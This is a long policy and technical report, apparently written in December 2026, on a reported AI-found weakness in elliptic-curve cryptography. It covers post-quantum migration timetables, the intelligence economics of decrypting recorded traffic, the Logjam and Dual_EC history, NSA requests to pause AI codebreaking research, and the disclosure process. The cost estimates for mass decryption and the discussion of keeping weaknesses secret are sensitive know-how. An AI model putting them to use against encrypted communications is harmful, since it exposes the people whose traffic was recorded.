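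For everything else, NIST published a timetable on 27 October in the final version of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The timetable deprecates RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030, meaning organisations may still use them at their own risk, and disallows them after 2035.

NIST reopened that timetable five weeks later, on 3 December. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and said it was urgent to re-evaluate its projections in light of what AI could now do (NIST, 2026). It also promised a "more aggressive" deprecation timeline "soon", but *One December week of post-quantum statements, and what they leave out* (Reviery, 2026) found no such timeline on 7 December.

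| Who must move | What | Target | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 | Otto |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Cloudflare | All its systems | End of 2027, moved from 2029 | GeekRadar |
| Google and Microsoft | Full migration | 2029, set before December | Coker |
| Important US civilian systems | Key agreement | 31 December 2030 | Coker |
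| UK organisations | Highest priorities | 1 January 2031 | Reviery |
| Important US civilian systems | Signatures | 31 December 2031 | Coker |
| Other users of NIST standards | End of RSA and ECC | 2035, under review | EconoTimes |

Chrome's March 2027 deadline for certificate authorities with P-256 keys comes before Google's own deadline. Meeting it would remove a suspect curve but would not complete the switch to post-quantum cryptography.

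Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare, which have inside knowledge of the December findings, brought their dates forward, and the two AI companies intend to finish their critical systems earlier still. The UK's NCSC had also been briefed, by the NSA, but left its dates unchanged. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's technology chief called the discovery "new" and "valid". The difference in dates is little evidence of how severe the weakness is, because a technology company can order changes to its own servers, whereas the NCSC's timetable also has to work for hospitals and power stations.

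The 73% figure overstates how far the whole migration has progressed. It excludes traffic between machines and covers one network, where Cloudflare could update its side of every connection and a few browser makers could update most of the other side. The share was already over 65% in April (Cloudflare, 2026), and growth has slowed now that the easiest part is done. The head of the security company Artemis told gHale that 95% of the certificates it saw among its customers used 2,048-bit RSA and none were post-quantum. Those RSA certificates are not exposed to the AI discovery if it affects only elliptic curves, but a quantum computer would still break them.

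NIST estimates that adopting the new algorithms across all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years. Even if it takes only 10, Mosca's test fails for any break within that time, including for data that needs no lasting secrecy. Organisations can reduce their risk sooner by moving their most sensitive systems first. The White House budget office (OMB) therefore asked agencies in *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) to remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030, rather than replace everything.

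### Testing and repairing cryptography with AI

AI can help protection keep up by finding weak schemes before anyone depends on them. HAWK is the clearest example so far, because its designers withdrew it before it could become a standard. If the same attack had appeared after adoption, every user would have had to go through the steps above. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their testing by arguing that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

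A scheme's survival under AI attack is useful evidence of its security only if the attacks were good. If the model gives up early, as Mythos Preview first did on AES, the result provides little reassurance. Testers therefore also need to try the model on schemes with known flaws to see how often it misses them.

#### Machine-checked proofs

Computers can also check the mathematical arguments for a scheme's security. In Lean, people or AI models write a proof as code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the last. AI models wrote the Lean proofs that accompanied Anthropic's November lattice papers. Such proofs could spare experts from checking by hand, which took weeks for the attack on shortened AES.

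Lean would not have accepted the mistaken proof that led KINDI's designers to omit a safety check, if someone had described the scheme correctly. People still have to verify that description, because Lean doesn't check whether the definitions match the real scheme. Even a checked security proof usually shows only that breaking the scheme would require solving the underlying problem, not that the problem is hard.

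#### Verified code

The same tools can prove that software follows a specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests try only some. Chrome and Firefox have used elliptic-curve code with such proofs for years. Specialists wrote those proofs at considerable expense, but AI models that write proofs well could make them affordable for many more libraries.

The specification has to cover more than correct answers. In 2023 researchers found that widely copied code for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, divided secret values by a fixed number. The code's answers were all correct, but on some processors the time this division takes depends on the secret, so an attacker who measured response times could recover the private key. Some of the researchers noticed the problem because, while verifying their own implementation, they were also checking that its timing did not depend on secrets.

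#### Faster repair

In measured results, AI does better at finding mistakes in code than at writing verified replacements. Open-source maintainers had already fallen behind on AI-reported flaws by May, so the time saved in finding flaws does not shorten the whole process by the same amount.

AI models have similar limits when searching for old cryptography. A model can read millions of lines of code, list each place that uses P-256 and draft the code to replace it. Old cryptography is harder to find in sealed products, archived data and equipment that nobody remembers installing. The most important measure of such a tool is how many uses it misses, since one forgotten key can leave a system open to forgery.

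### The case against haste

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, supports the migration but objects to the NSA's word "immediate". In the institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), he points out that several of the six actions must happen in order and that the full list will take months or years. He wants organisations to begin at once but not to rush the new algorithms onto equipment that can't handle them, which he thinks would almost guarantee outages. Buyers also have few tested products to choose from, since only 16 post-quantum implementations had passed the government's validation tests as of September.

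New code also brings new flaws. The timing leak in Kyber's code was a practical danger to some users when nobody could attack the underlying mathematics. Hybrids protect against a flaw that exposes only the ML-KEM secret, but they need more code and computation, and a memory error in that extra code could expose the whole server. EconoTimes notes that NIST warns of the added complexity, cost and security risks.

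These objections apply most strongly to certificates and devices, where a mistake can lock out legitimate users or leave a machine unable to start. They are weaker for hybrid key agreement, which browsers already use very widely. Engineers can reverse a failed update, usually within hours or days, but they can't take back traffic that an adversary recorded during a delay. It therefore makes sense to turn on hybrids for sensitive traffic now, and to introduce new certificates in stages, with a way to roll them back.

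Reliance on lattices is a more lasting concern. One mathematical advance could weaken both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Anthropic's November papers made that possibility harder to dismiss. Staying with elliptic curves would also leave much of the internet dependent on a single family, as it is now.

NIST has alternatives that do not use lattices. Its standard SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, and NIST says organisations can use it now. SLH-DSA signatures take at least 7,856 bytes, which is too much for many web connections but acceptable for a firmware update that a device checks once. Hash-based signatures are therefore a good choice for devices whose keys nobody can change later. In 2025, NIST chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup to ML-KEM for key agreement. Until HQC is widely available, combining ML-KEM with a strong elliptic curve is the most practical protection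 against an unexpected advance in attacks on lattices.

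## What would states gain and lose in intelligence?

New encryption cannot protect traffic that someone has already recorded, so a practical attack on elliptic curves would most help the few states that have recorded foreign traffic for years. Those states also have much to lose, and they could not expect to keep the attack to themselves for long if several AI developers could find it too.

### Why interception matters as much as mathematics

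A mathematical attack turns a recorded handshake into a key. To get intelligence from it, an agency also needs the recording, enough computing power to run the attack, and a target who keeps using the weak method.

Getting a usable recording is difficult. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents, some of which described how the agency decrypted virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted tunnels that organisations use to connect offices and staff. The 2015 Logjam study, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, reconstructed the process. The agency's system, TURMOIL, needed both halves of the handshake, so when the two directions travelled by different routes, the agency had to collect both and match them. It then held the encrypted traffic for up to 15 minutes while computers at its headquarters and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tried to recover the key. For many connections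 it also needed a password that the two ends had agreed in advance, which analysts looked for in router settings and administrators' messages.

A state with few interception points would fail at the first of these steps, however good its mathematicians were. Suppose one recorded session in 100,000 is worth $1 million to read. An agency with 10 million sessions then holds 100 valuable ones, while an agency with 100,000 holds one. The same attack is worth a hundred times as much to the first agency, provided it can guess which sessions to open. It has to guess from who was talking, when and for how long, and patterns in that information are easier to see in a larger archive. Language models can then sort what it decrypts.

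A state that can intercept little traffic abroad can still record connections inside its borders, including those of its dissidents and foreign embassies. A small interception system may be enough for a government mainly interested in these targets.

Decrypting a recording also leaves no trace on the target's systems, whereas a forged certificate or software update leaves evidence that the victim may keep and show to an expert. An agency that wants to hide its attack would therefore use the attack mostly to read messages and save forgery for rare cases.

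### How many keys $100 million buys

Suppose recovering one elliptic-curve key costs $1 million. With forward secrecy, every session has its own key, so decrypting 100 sessions would cost $100 million. An agency would spend that much only on targets it already knew were important.

Breaking a long-lived key is much better value. Encrypted email usually relies on a key that the recipient keeps for years. If a foreign ministry receives 500 encrypted emails a day under one key and replaces the key every three years, breaking it for $1 million opens about 550,000 messages, at less than $2 each. Some web servers have also reused keys that should have been fresh. In the Logjam paper's sample of servers that offered an older form of key agreement, 15% sent the same key share in all 20 test handshakes.

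The figure of 100 sessions assumes that breaking one key doesn't help with the next, but in the best published attack on ordinary elliptic curves, it helps somewhat. The attacker's computer takes long random walks along the curve and stores some of the points as landmarks. It can work out a key when two walks reach the same landmark. Landmarks from earlier keys on the same curve remain useful, so the total work grows only with the square root of the number of keys. Breaking 100 keys would cost $10 million instead of $100 million, and $100 million would be enough to break 10,000.

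#### Logjam

The saving can be far larger with the older key agreement based on remainders, which the Logjam study examined. Millions of servers used the same few primes as the modulus because standards and popular software had built them in. For a 512-bit prime, the researchers spent a week on the shared part of the computation and could then recover an individual key in a median of 70 seconds.

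For a 1,024-bit prime, the shared computation would take an estimated 45 million core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. Recovering each key would then take about 30 core-days. The shared computation would therefore take as much processor time as recovering about 550 million keys.

They estimated that the hardware to finish the main part of that computation in a year would cost hundreds of millions of dollars if the agency designed its own chips. The US budget for the programme that includes the NSA was $10.5 billion in 2012. Breaking one prime would have let an eavesdropper read typical connections to about two-thirds of VPN servers, 26% of SSH servers and 18% of the million most popular websites. Breaking nine more would have raised the share of websites to 24% and added nothing for VPNs or SSH.

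The table applies these patterns to the illustrative $100 million budget. In the last row, the agency spends $99 million on the shared computation and the rest on individual keys at the Logjam ratio.

| How the cost behaves | Keys opened | Average cost per key |
|---|---|---|
| Every key costs $1 million | 100 | $1 million |
| The first key costs $1 million, with the square-root saving | 10,000 | $10,000 |
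| One shared computation, then cheap keys | About 5.5 million | About $18 |

An agency with only 100 keys has to know in advance whose messages it wants to read, but 5.5 million keys would let it search for people it has never heard of. Nobody outside the companies and governments involved knows which row is closest to the weakness behind the December warning.

It is also uncertain whether the NSA ever carried out the Logjam computation. The researchers thought it explained the leaked VPN documents better than other theories, mainly because the agency could decrypt traffic from a wide range of devices. But one document gives a target of 100,000 keys an hour. At 30 core-days per key, that would take 72 million cores running constantly, 240 times as many as the largest US supercomputer had in 2015. Either custom chips did most of the computing or many of the keys were obtained in an easier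 way. The researchers acknowledged that other documents mention software planted on VPN devices.

"Imperfect Forward Secrecy" recommended moving to elliptic curves, partly because known attacks on curves gain much less from computation shared across targets. That was sound advice in 2015, but following it also moved a large part of the world's traffic from a few shared primes to a few shared curves.

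### How earlier advantages ended

The German armed forces used the Enigma cipher machine throughout the Second World War. Polish mathematicians had worked out its wiring in 1932, and they shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. The Allies took care to give Germany other explanations for their successes, such as by letting a convoy's crew see a reconnaissance aircraft before attacking the convoy. German investigators considered several times whether someone was reading Enigma and decided that nobody was. The public learned only in 1974 that the Allies had been reading it.

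Even so, the Allies lost access for long periods. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines a machine with a fourth rotor, and the Allies could not read that traffic for about ten months. The navy had shut them out without knowing that anyone had broken the old machine. Similarly, before the December 2026 warning, any state that could read elliptic-curve connections was already losing access to web traffic, because most browsers had switched to hybrid key agreement out of concern about quantum computers.

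Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in February 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought it in 1970 and rigged many of its products. Germany left the partnership in the 1990s, and the CIA sold the company's assets in 2018. The operation continued for decades even though the company repeatedly came under suspicion, as when Iran arrested one of its salesmen in 1992. Customers could not easily check the machines, and many had no better supplier.

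The Dual_EC random-number generator had a shorter life because outsiders could study it. Software makes keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys. Dual_EC used two points on an elliptic curve. Anyone who chose a secret number and used it to compute one point from the other could predict the generator's output after seeing a little of it. Koblitz and Menezes recount in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015) that the published standard did not explain where its two points came from.

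Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the possible back door in Dual_EC in 2007, about a year after NIST published the standard. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that Snowden's documents confirmed it. Dual_EC was about a thousand times slower than its competitors, so there was little obvious reason to use it. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had secretly paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. NIST withdrew its support in 2014.

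In December 2015 the equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that intruders had altered the software in its firewalls. Researchers found that in 2012 the intruders had replaced the design's point Q with one of their own, which would have let them decrypt VPN traffic passing through the devices.

### Did the NSA already know of a weakness in elliptic curves?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote on 5 December that the weaknesses they found "have always existed". Soghoian thinks the underlying question is who found them first, and that only people with access to classified information can answer it. The most recent American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War.

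#### The change of August 2015

Suspicion centres on the NSA's sudden loss of enthusiasm for elliptic curves in 2015. The agency had been their most important supporter for two decades. At a standards meeting in December 1995, after RSA's backers questioned the safety of elliptic curves, the NSA's representative left to make a phone call and returned to say that the agency considered them secure enough for all US government agencies, including the Federal Reserve. In 2003 the NSA paid $25 million to license patents on them.

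In August 2015, the NSA advised waiting for post-quantum methods, removed P-256 from its approved list, kept P-384 and added 3,072-bit RSA. Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and his colleague Menezes heard that neither NIST nor the researchers in the NSA's defensive division had known the announcement was coming.

They doubted the official explanation, which was progress in quantum computing. Snowden's documents showed that the NSA's work on quantum computers was one part of a $79.7 million programme. An agency that expected one soon would have spent far more.

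One theory Koblitz and Menezes considered was that the NSA had an attack whose work grows only as the cube root of the number of points on the curve, which would explain why it kept P-384 but dropped P-256. Bernstein and Lange had published an algorithm with that running time in 2013, but for a 256-bit curve it needs a preparatory computation of about 2^171 operations, far more than the 2^128 needed to break a single key directly. The NSA would have needed a version with vastly less preparation, which Koblitz and Menezes thought it could conceivably have had.

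The agency had acted on secret knowledge before. In 1993 it proposed a hash function called SHA, and two years later it made a small change to it without saying why. About a decade later, outside researchers found fast attacks on the original version that did not work on the changed one.

Koblitz and Menezes still thought it unlikely that the NSA could break elliptic curves. Nobody who had seen Snowden's documents reported any sign that the agency was ahead of outside researchers, who had worked on the problem for thirty years without finding a general shortcut. The agency also had a strong reason not to promote a method it knew to be weak, since Russian or Chinese cryptographers might find the same weakness and use it against American users.

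If the reports about December's discovery are right, AI systems found something that people outside the agency had missed, and the argument from thirty years of failed attempts is now much weaker. The other two arguments are unaffected, although the last applies better to the years when the NSA was promoting P-256 than to the years after it stopped.

#### The rediscovery argument

Wang argued on 4 December 2026 that the AI companies had rediscovered an attack the NSA knew of by 2015, which was computationally demanding but feasible against 256-bit curves. New attacks tend to improve, so he asks how the agency could recommend P-384 within weeks if the discovery had surprised it. Long familiarity with the attack would explain its confidence. He thinks it would also explain why the NSA resisted hybrids for so long, since adding an elliptic curve to a post-quantum method takes little extra computation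 and would be pointless only if the curve were weak. Wang says Menezes now suspects the same.

The argument about P-384 is weaker than it looks. The companies could have calculated how the number of operations the attack needs grows with the size of the curve, and told the NSA. If the attack took about 2^128 operations on P-384, the agency could reasonably accept that curve for a few years without having studied the attack for a decade. NIST's signature standard now includes Ed25519, which uses Curve25519, although Wang writes that a 2017 plan to standardise that curve for government use failed.

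#### Innocent explanations

The 2015 list can be explained without any secret attack. The earlier list had two levels, with P-256 at the lower and P-384 at the higher. The new list had a single level, suitable for everything up to Top Secret, so it dropped P-256. The NSA also dropped the 128-bit version of AES in the same revision, and hardly anyone thinks that means it had broken AES. Koblitz and Menezes themselves suggested that the agency might have wanted a larger margin against ordinary improvements in attacks over several decades.

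3,072-bit RSA is harder to fit into this account because it offers only 128 bits of security. The NSA's reason was that old systems would stay in use longer than it had planned, and it did not want agencies to pay for two upgrades in a row. Koblitz and Menezes were unsure whether that made sense for government agencies, but thought it made no sense for companies, which also read the advice. They thought the NSA might have wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves after the Dual_EC scandal.

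The mismatch between RSA and P-384 would also fit the opposite theory, in which the NSA could break 3,072-bit RSA and steered its own users to P-384. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence for either theory. Koblitz and Menezes considered a secret attack on RSA somewhat more likely than one on elliptic curves, because factoring methods had improved repeatedly.

Prior knowledge is therefore possible, but the public evidence for it is thin. The details of the attack would help settle the question. A method that could break P-256 at great expense but could not break P-384 would closely match the 2015 list and make Wang's theory much more likely. If the weakness affected only curves that support pairings, most of his argument would fail.

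### The origin of the NIST curves

An older suspicion is that the NSA rigged P-256 and related curves when it created them. These curves have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated with remainders after division by a prime. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) explains that almost any b should be safe, as far as anyone knows, but someone with inside knowledge might pick a bad one.

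To prevent this, the standard required b to come from a seed passed through a hash function, so nobody could start with a weak curve and work backwards to a seed. But the NSA supplied the seeds without explaining them, and it could in principle have tried one after another until one produced a curve that only it knew to be weak. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician associated with the seeds, remembered that they came from hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he could not recall the exact words.

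His memory was wrong. On 16 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that its researchers had found the real method with Claude's help. The NSA had generated the seeds with drand48, an ordinary random-number generator, which it started with the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026) independently rewrote the procedure in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* and obtained the same seeds. The P-256 seed came from a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

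This leaves very little room for rigging. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and Valsorda generously allowed for a choice among the first 16 suitable curves from each starting time, which gives about a billion possibilities, or 2^30. To find a weak curve among them, the NSA would have needed a weakness that affected roughly one suitable curve in a billion. Around 2^219 curves would have that weakness, and everyone else would have had to miss it ever since. Bernstein and Lange described a cleverer method in 2017 that could have worked with far fewer weak curves, but it needed about 2^70 candidates, and Valsorda considers it completely ruled out.

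The procedure produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. Valsorda's allowance for 16 curves is more than enough to account for the skipped seeds.

The finding does not show that the curves are secure. An attack that works on every 256-bit curve would need no special seed, so P-256 could be honestly made and still be weak. The seeds also did not determine the primes, which the designers chose for fast arithmetic. An agency that made the curves in good faith in 1997 could have discovered an attack on them by 2015.

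Valsorda wrote in October that he would now recommend the NIST curves over Curve25519. Less than seven weeks later, he concluded that both P-256 and Curve25519 were probably much weaker than people had thought. These judgements are compatible because the first was about whether the curves' makers were honest, and the second was about a possible attack on all curves of that size.

### "Nobody but us"

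An agency that finds a weakness can report it so that it gets fixed, or keep it secret and use it. The case for keeping it secret is strongest when no other state can exploit it. American officials call such a weakness "nobody but us", or NOBUS. The US government has an official process for making these decisions.

How long a state can expect to be the only one exploiting a weakness depends on what keeps others out. With Dual_EC, the barrier was a secret number, k. Koblitz and Menezes point out that even the best mathematicians in Russia and China could not have calculated it, but the Juniper intruders got round this by putting in a number of their own. With Logjam, the barrier was money, and it falls as computers get cheaper. A mathematical discovery has the weakest protection, because it is safe only until someone else has the same idea.

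Koblitz and Menezes made this point in 2015, when the second discoverer would have been a human mathematician. OpenAI's reported replication of Anthropic's result suggests that AI shortens the wait for a second discovery. Wang concludes that "there are no maths secrets anymore" and expects a Chinese model to find the same result within months to a year.

That goes further than the evidence, because Wang relies on his untested belief that language models can now produce every mathematical result humans have discovered. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was well behind Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's July benchmark. But models have improved since, and press reports have suggested where to look.

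The number of laboratories searching for an attack matters as much as their skill. If each has a 5% chance of finding it in any month, a single laboratory has a 54% chance of not finding it within a year. With four searching independently, the chance that all of them fail is less than 9%. In practice that chance would be somewhat higher, because laboratories are not fully independent and a problem that one model cannot solve may also be too hard for similar models.

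A state that keeps a weakness secret also may not find out when a rival discovers it, because the rival has the same reason to hide it. Each could go on believing that only it knew of the weakness while the other read its traffic.

The doctrine makes the most sense for a weakness that is expensive to exploit, affects mainly foreigners and will soon disappear anyway. An attack limited to 256-bit curves might once have met those conditions, since the NSA had already told the owners of classified systems to use P-384. But by the time of the December warning, at least two companies had the result. Leaving the weakness unrepaired would have meant relying on no third laboratory finding it.

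A state that publishes a warning without the method keeps part of its advantage. Careful organisations switch encryption, but the state can still read the messages of slower ones, along with older messages it has recorded. Rivals still have to find the attack themselves. There is no public evidence that the NSA is using the attack this way, but it could if the attack is practical.

### The cost to a state's own secrets

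Halderman and Heninger (2015), who worked on the Logjam study, wrote that a vulnerability on that scale "is indiscriminate" and harms American citizens and companies as well. A weakness in common elliptic curves would also be indiscriminate. Wang notes that Chrome, Firefox, Signal, WhatsApp and the VPN software WireGuard have all relied on Curve25519, and US officials, defence contractors and engineers also use these products.

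Classified American systems are probably better protected, provided their owners followed the 2015 list and the attack does not extend to P-384. The NSA also advised users with very long-lived secrets to add a layer of AES with keys shared in advance, which an attack on elliptic curves would not break. The attack would therefore mainly expose the much larger body of sensitive but unclassified material, such as contractors' designs, diplomats' travel plans and talks between officials and companies. A rival could learn a good deal about classified work from this material.

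A state can make some of the traffic a rival has recorded less useful. It can change passwords that passed over old connections, assume that a counterpart knows its past negotiating positions, and move people whose identities may have leaked. These measures cost money and disrupt work, and a government has to decide on them without knowing whether anyone has read the recordings. A state can do nothing about a secret that stays true, such as the design of a submarine.

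### Allies and smaller states

Allies have been targets as well as partners. Crypto AG's customers included NATO members such as Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, but the Soviet Union and China never bought its machines. The scheme worked best against countries that had to buy encryption from abroad and trusted a neutral supplier.

Access to early information is uneven in the same way. Before Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and AES in July, it shared them with the US government and industry partners. The NSA briefed Britain's NCSC about the later discovery. Most other governments have had to work from the same vague statements and press reports as the public. Their experts can follow the general advice to migrate but cannot judge which of their old messages are at risk or which systems to replace first.

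A small state with no frontier AI laboratory and little foreign interception gains almost nothing from a secret attack on a common elliptic curve. It is better off if the discoverers publish enough for everyone to identify and replace the weak systems. Even a partial warning would help it more than none, because the post-quantum standards are public and its citizens get the new key agreement through ordinary browser updates. Government VPNs and embassy equipment need separate upgrades. States that cannot afford to replace them soon will have readable communications for longest, and a large agency that has lost access to better-defended targets may have spare computing power to use against them.

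## Who decides whether AI codebreaking research continues and its findings are published?

As of 8 December 2026, US officials have published no rule on whether companies may use AI to search for weaknesses in encryption, or on what they must do with any they find. The NSA and three AI operators have been deciding both questions in private. According to anonymous sources, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI stopped this research because the NSA asked them to, and the agency has since sent AI companies draft rules.

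### The pauses and the draft rules

In talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and VandeHei could not tell whether all of them did.

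Two sources told Reuters that Google effectively stopped its cryptography research in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October, according to the 6 December report quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report from three days earlier, which said that the agency wanted the two companies to halt their work and confine anything further to a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA. Some research may therefore be continuing.

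The official responses don't settle the matter. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but an agency could ask for a halt to one kind of research without slowing AI in general. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI does not mention a pause. It describes testing models' codebreaking ability in the present tense and calls the practice valuable. Anthropic also published its lattice papers on 30 November, well after its reported pause began, so any pause either did not cover that work or allowed Anthropic to publish what it had already found.

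The draft rules have three parts:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant findings.
- AI operators would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intends these as formal requirements, who would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) adds that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption research.

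| Measure | Status on 8 December | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research pauses at three companies | Reportedly in effect | Anonymous sources |
| New safeguards on what models will help with | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI | Their joint statement |
| Security clearances | Proposed | Anonymous sources |
| First look for the NSA | Proposed, though both companies already reported their December findings to the government | Anonymous sources and the joint statement |
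| NSA limits on commercial users | Proposed | Anonymous sources |
| Legal power to impose any of this | Unclear | Reuters could not establish it |

The clearance rule could exclude many of the people who do this research, because the US government normally gives clearances only to citizens and American AI companies employ specialists from all over the world. One of Reuters' sources said officials might classify some foreign cryptographers' work and then bar them from reading it.

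#### Limits on customers

Anthropic and OpenAI are already doing part of what the third rule would require. They say they are strengthening safeguards so that the models they sell and those they use themselves won't help anyone devise attacks on common encryption methods. OpenAI had set a precedent for restricting a dangerous skill without withholding a whole model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but limit the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first.

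Such limits are hard to draw in cryptography because attackers and reviewers do the same work. A mathematician checks whether ML-KEM is safe by trying to break it. ML-KEM is now among the most widely used methods on the web, so a strict filter would stop outside experts from using the best models to test it. A filter that covered only widely used methods would still allow tests of new candidates such as HAWK.

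Customers can also switch to open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which can already break many weaker schemes. Nobody can add a safeguard to copies already downloaded. For now, limits on commercial models matter most for attacks that only the strongest models can find.

### Which laws could apply?

An agency can make a request without any special power, but a company may have reason not to treat it as optional. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice, although a June executive order had called for voluntary cooperation and said no licence was required. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected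 or pulled back several models, and likens the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

The June order is an imperfect precedent for controlling research. Export rules cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country, and technical information that someone in the United States gives to a foreign national. They could stop a company from sharing an unpublished attack with a foreign employee, but they do not obviously stop its American employees from looking for one. They also exempt information that is already public and much research intended for publication.

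Under President Obama's 2009 executive order, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had a part in producing it. An attack that a company finds with its own model and money does not clearly qualify. A result from a team working closely with the NSA might qualify, so the reported request for such a team could have legal as well as practical consequences.

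#### The export controls of the 1990s

Until 1996 the United States regulated most encryption software as a munition. Exporters generally needed a licence for software that used keys longer than 40 bits, so Netscape sold a weaker version of its browser abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one of its 40-bit keys in eight days using idle time on about 120 computers. The government moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules in 1996 and relaxed most of the remaining limits in 2000.

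By then, strong encryption was available from programmers in other countries, so the controls did little to keep it from foreigners. But they did lasting harm to Americans, because many servers went on supporting the weak "export" options long after anyone needed them. In 2015 the Logjam researchers showed that an interceptor could trick modern browsers and servers into using 512-bit export keys, then break those keys.

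The controls also treated the same code differently in print and on disk. In 1994 the State Department allowed the engineer Phil Karn to export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, but not a floppy disk containing source code printed in it. A federal court upheld that decision in 1996. Other courts treated source code as protected speech. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme unconstitutionally restrained it. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

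These rulings would help a researcher whom the government barred from publishing an attack. They would be less useful to a company that wants to run a model for weeks to find an attack, because no court has decided whether the First Amendment protects that activity. The aims also differ, since officials in the 1990s tried to stop strong encryption from leaving the country, while the NSA's proposals would restrict the search for weak encryption within it.

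If the NSA only made a request, there may be no order to challenge. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that officials could not use informal pressure and veiled threats to censor booksellers. A challenger would have to show that the NSA's request was such a threat, and a company that agreed willingly would have little reason to try.

In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA for comment before publishing them, with the freedom to ignore the agency's advice. The system had little lasting effect, partly because the field soon grew well beyond the people who had agreed to it. The NSA has a better chance of making voluntary review work today because only a few companies run the strongest models.

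### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government already uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to reveal security flaws its agencies know about. The Obama administration established the process, and the White House published its charter in November 2017. "Equities" are agencies' competing interests in a flaw. Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, argued for keeping some flaws secret to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", as quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017).

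The charter sets out these steps:

1. An agency learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. It reports the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, the agencies have seven business days to reach a consensus. Otherwise the case goes to the Equities Review Board.
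4. The board looks for a consensus and, if it cannot find one, decides by majority vote. A losing agency can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the product's maker within seven business days. If not, the board reconsiders the flaw each year.

The board has members from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, along with the White House budget office, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department. NIST, which is responsible for civilian cryptographic standards, is represented only indirectly, through the Commerce Department.

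The members weigh four kinds of interest. The defensive interest depends on how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether users would install a fix. The members weigh this against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations. They also consider how relations with industry and with other countries would be affected if it came out that the government knew about the flaw. The charter assigns no numerical weights, so two boards could reach opposite decisions from the same facts.

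Some flaws are exempt because agreements with foreign or private partners, or sensitive operations, restrict their disclosure. The agency concerned lists these flaws internally and reports them directly to the board's chair, under categories set out in a classified annex. The process does not cover configuration mistakes or products designed without security features.

The public cannot check how well the process works. The director of national intelligence's office said that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten they had considered in earlier years. It did not say how many they kept secret. Soghoian thinks the scales are "tilted".

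#### EternalBlue

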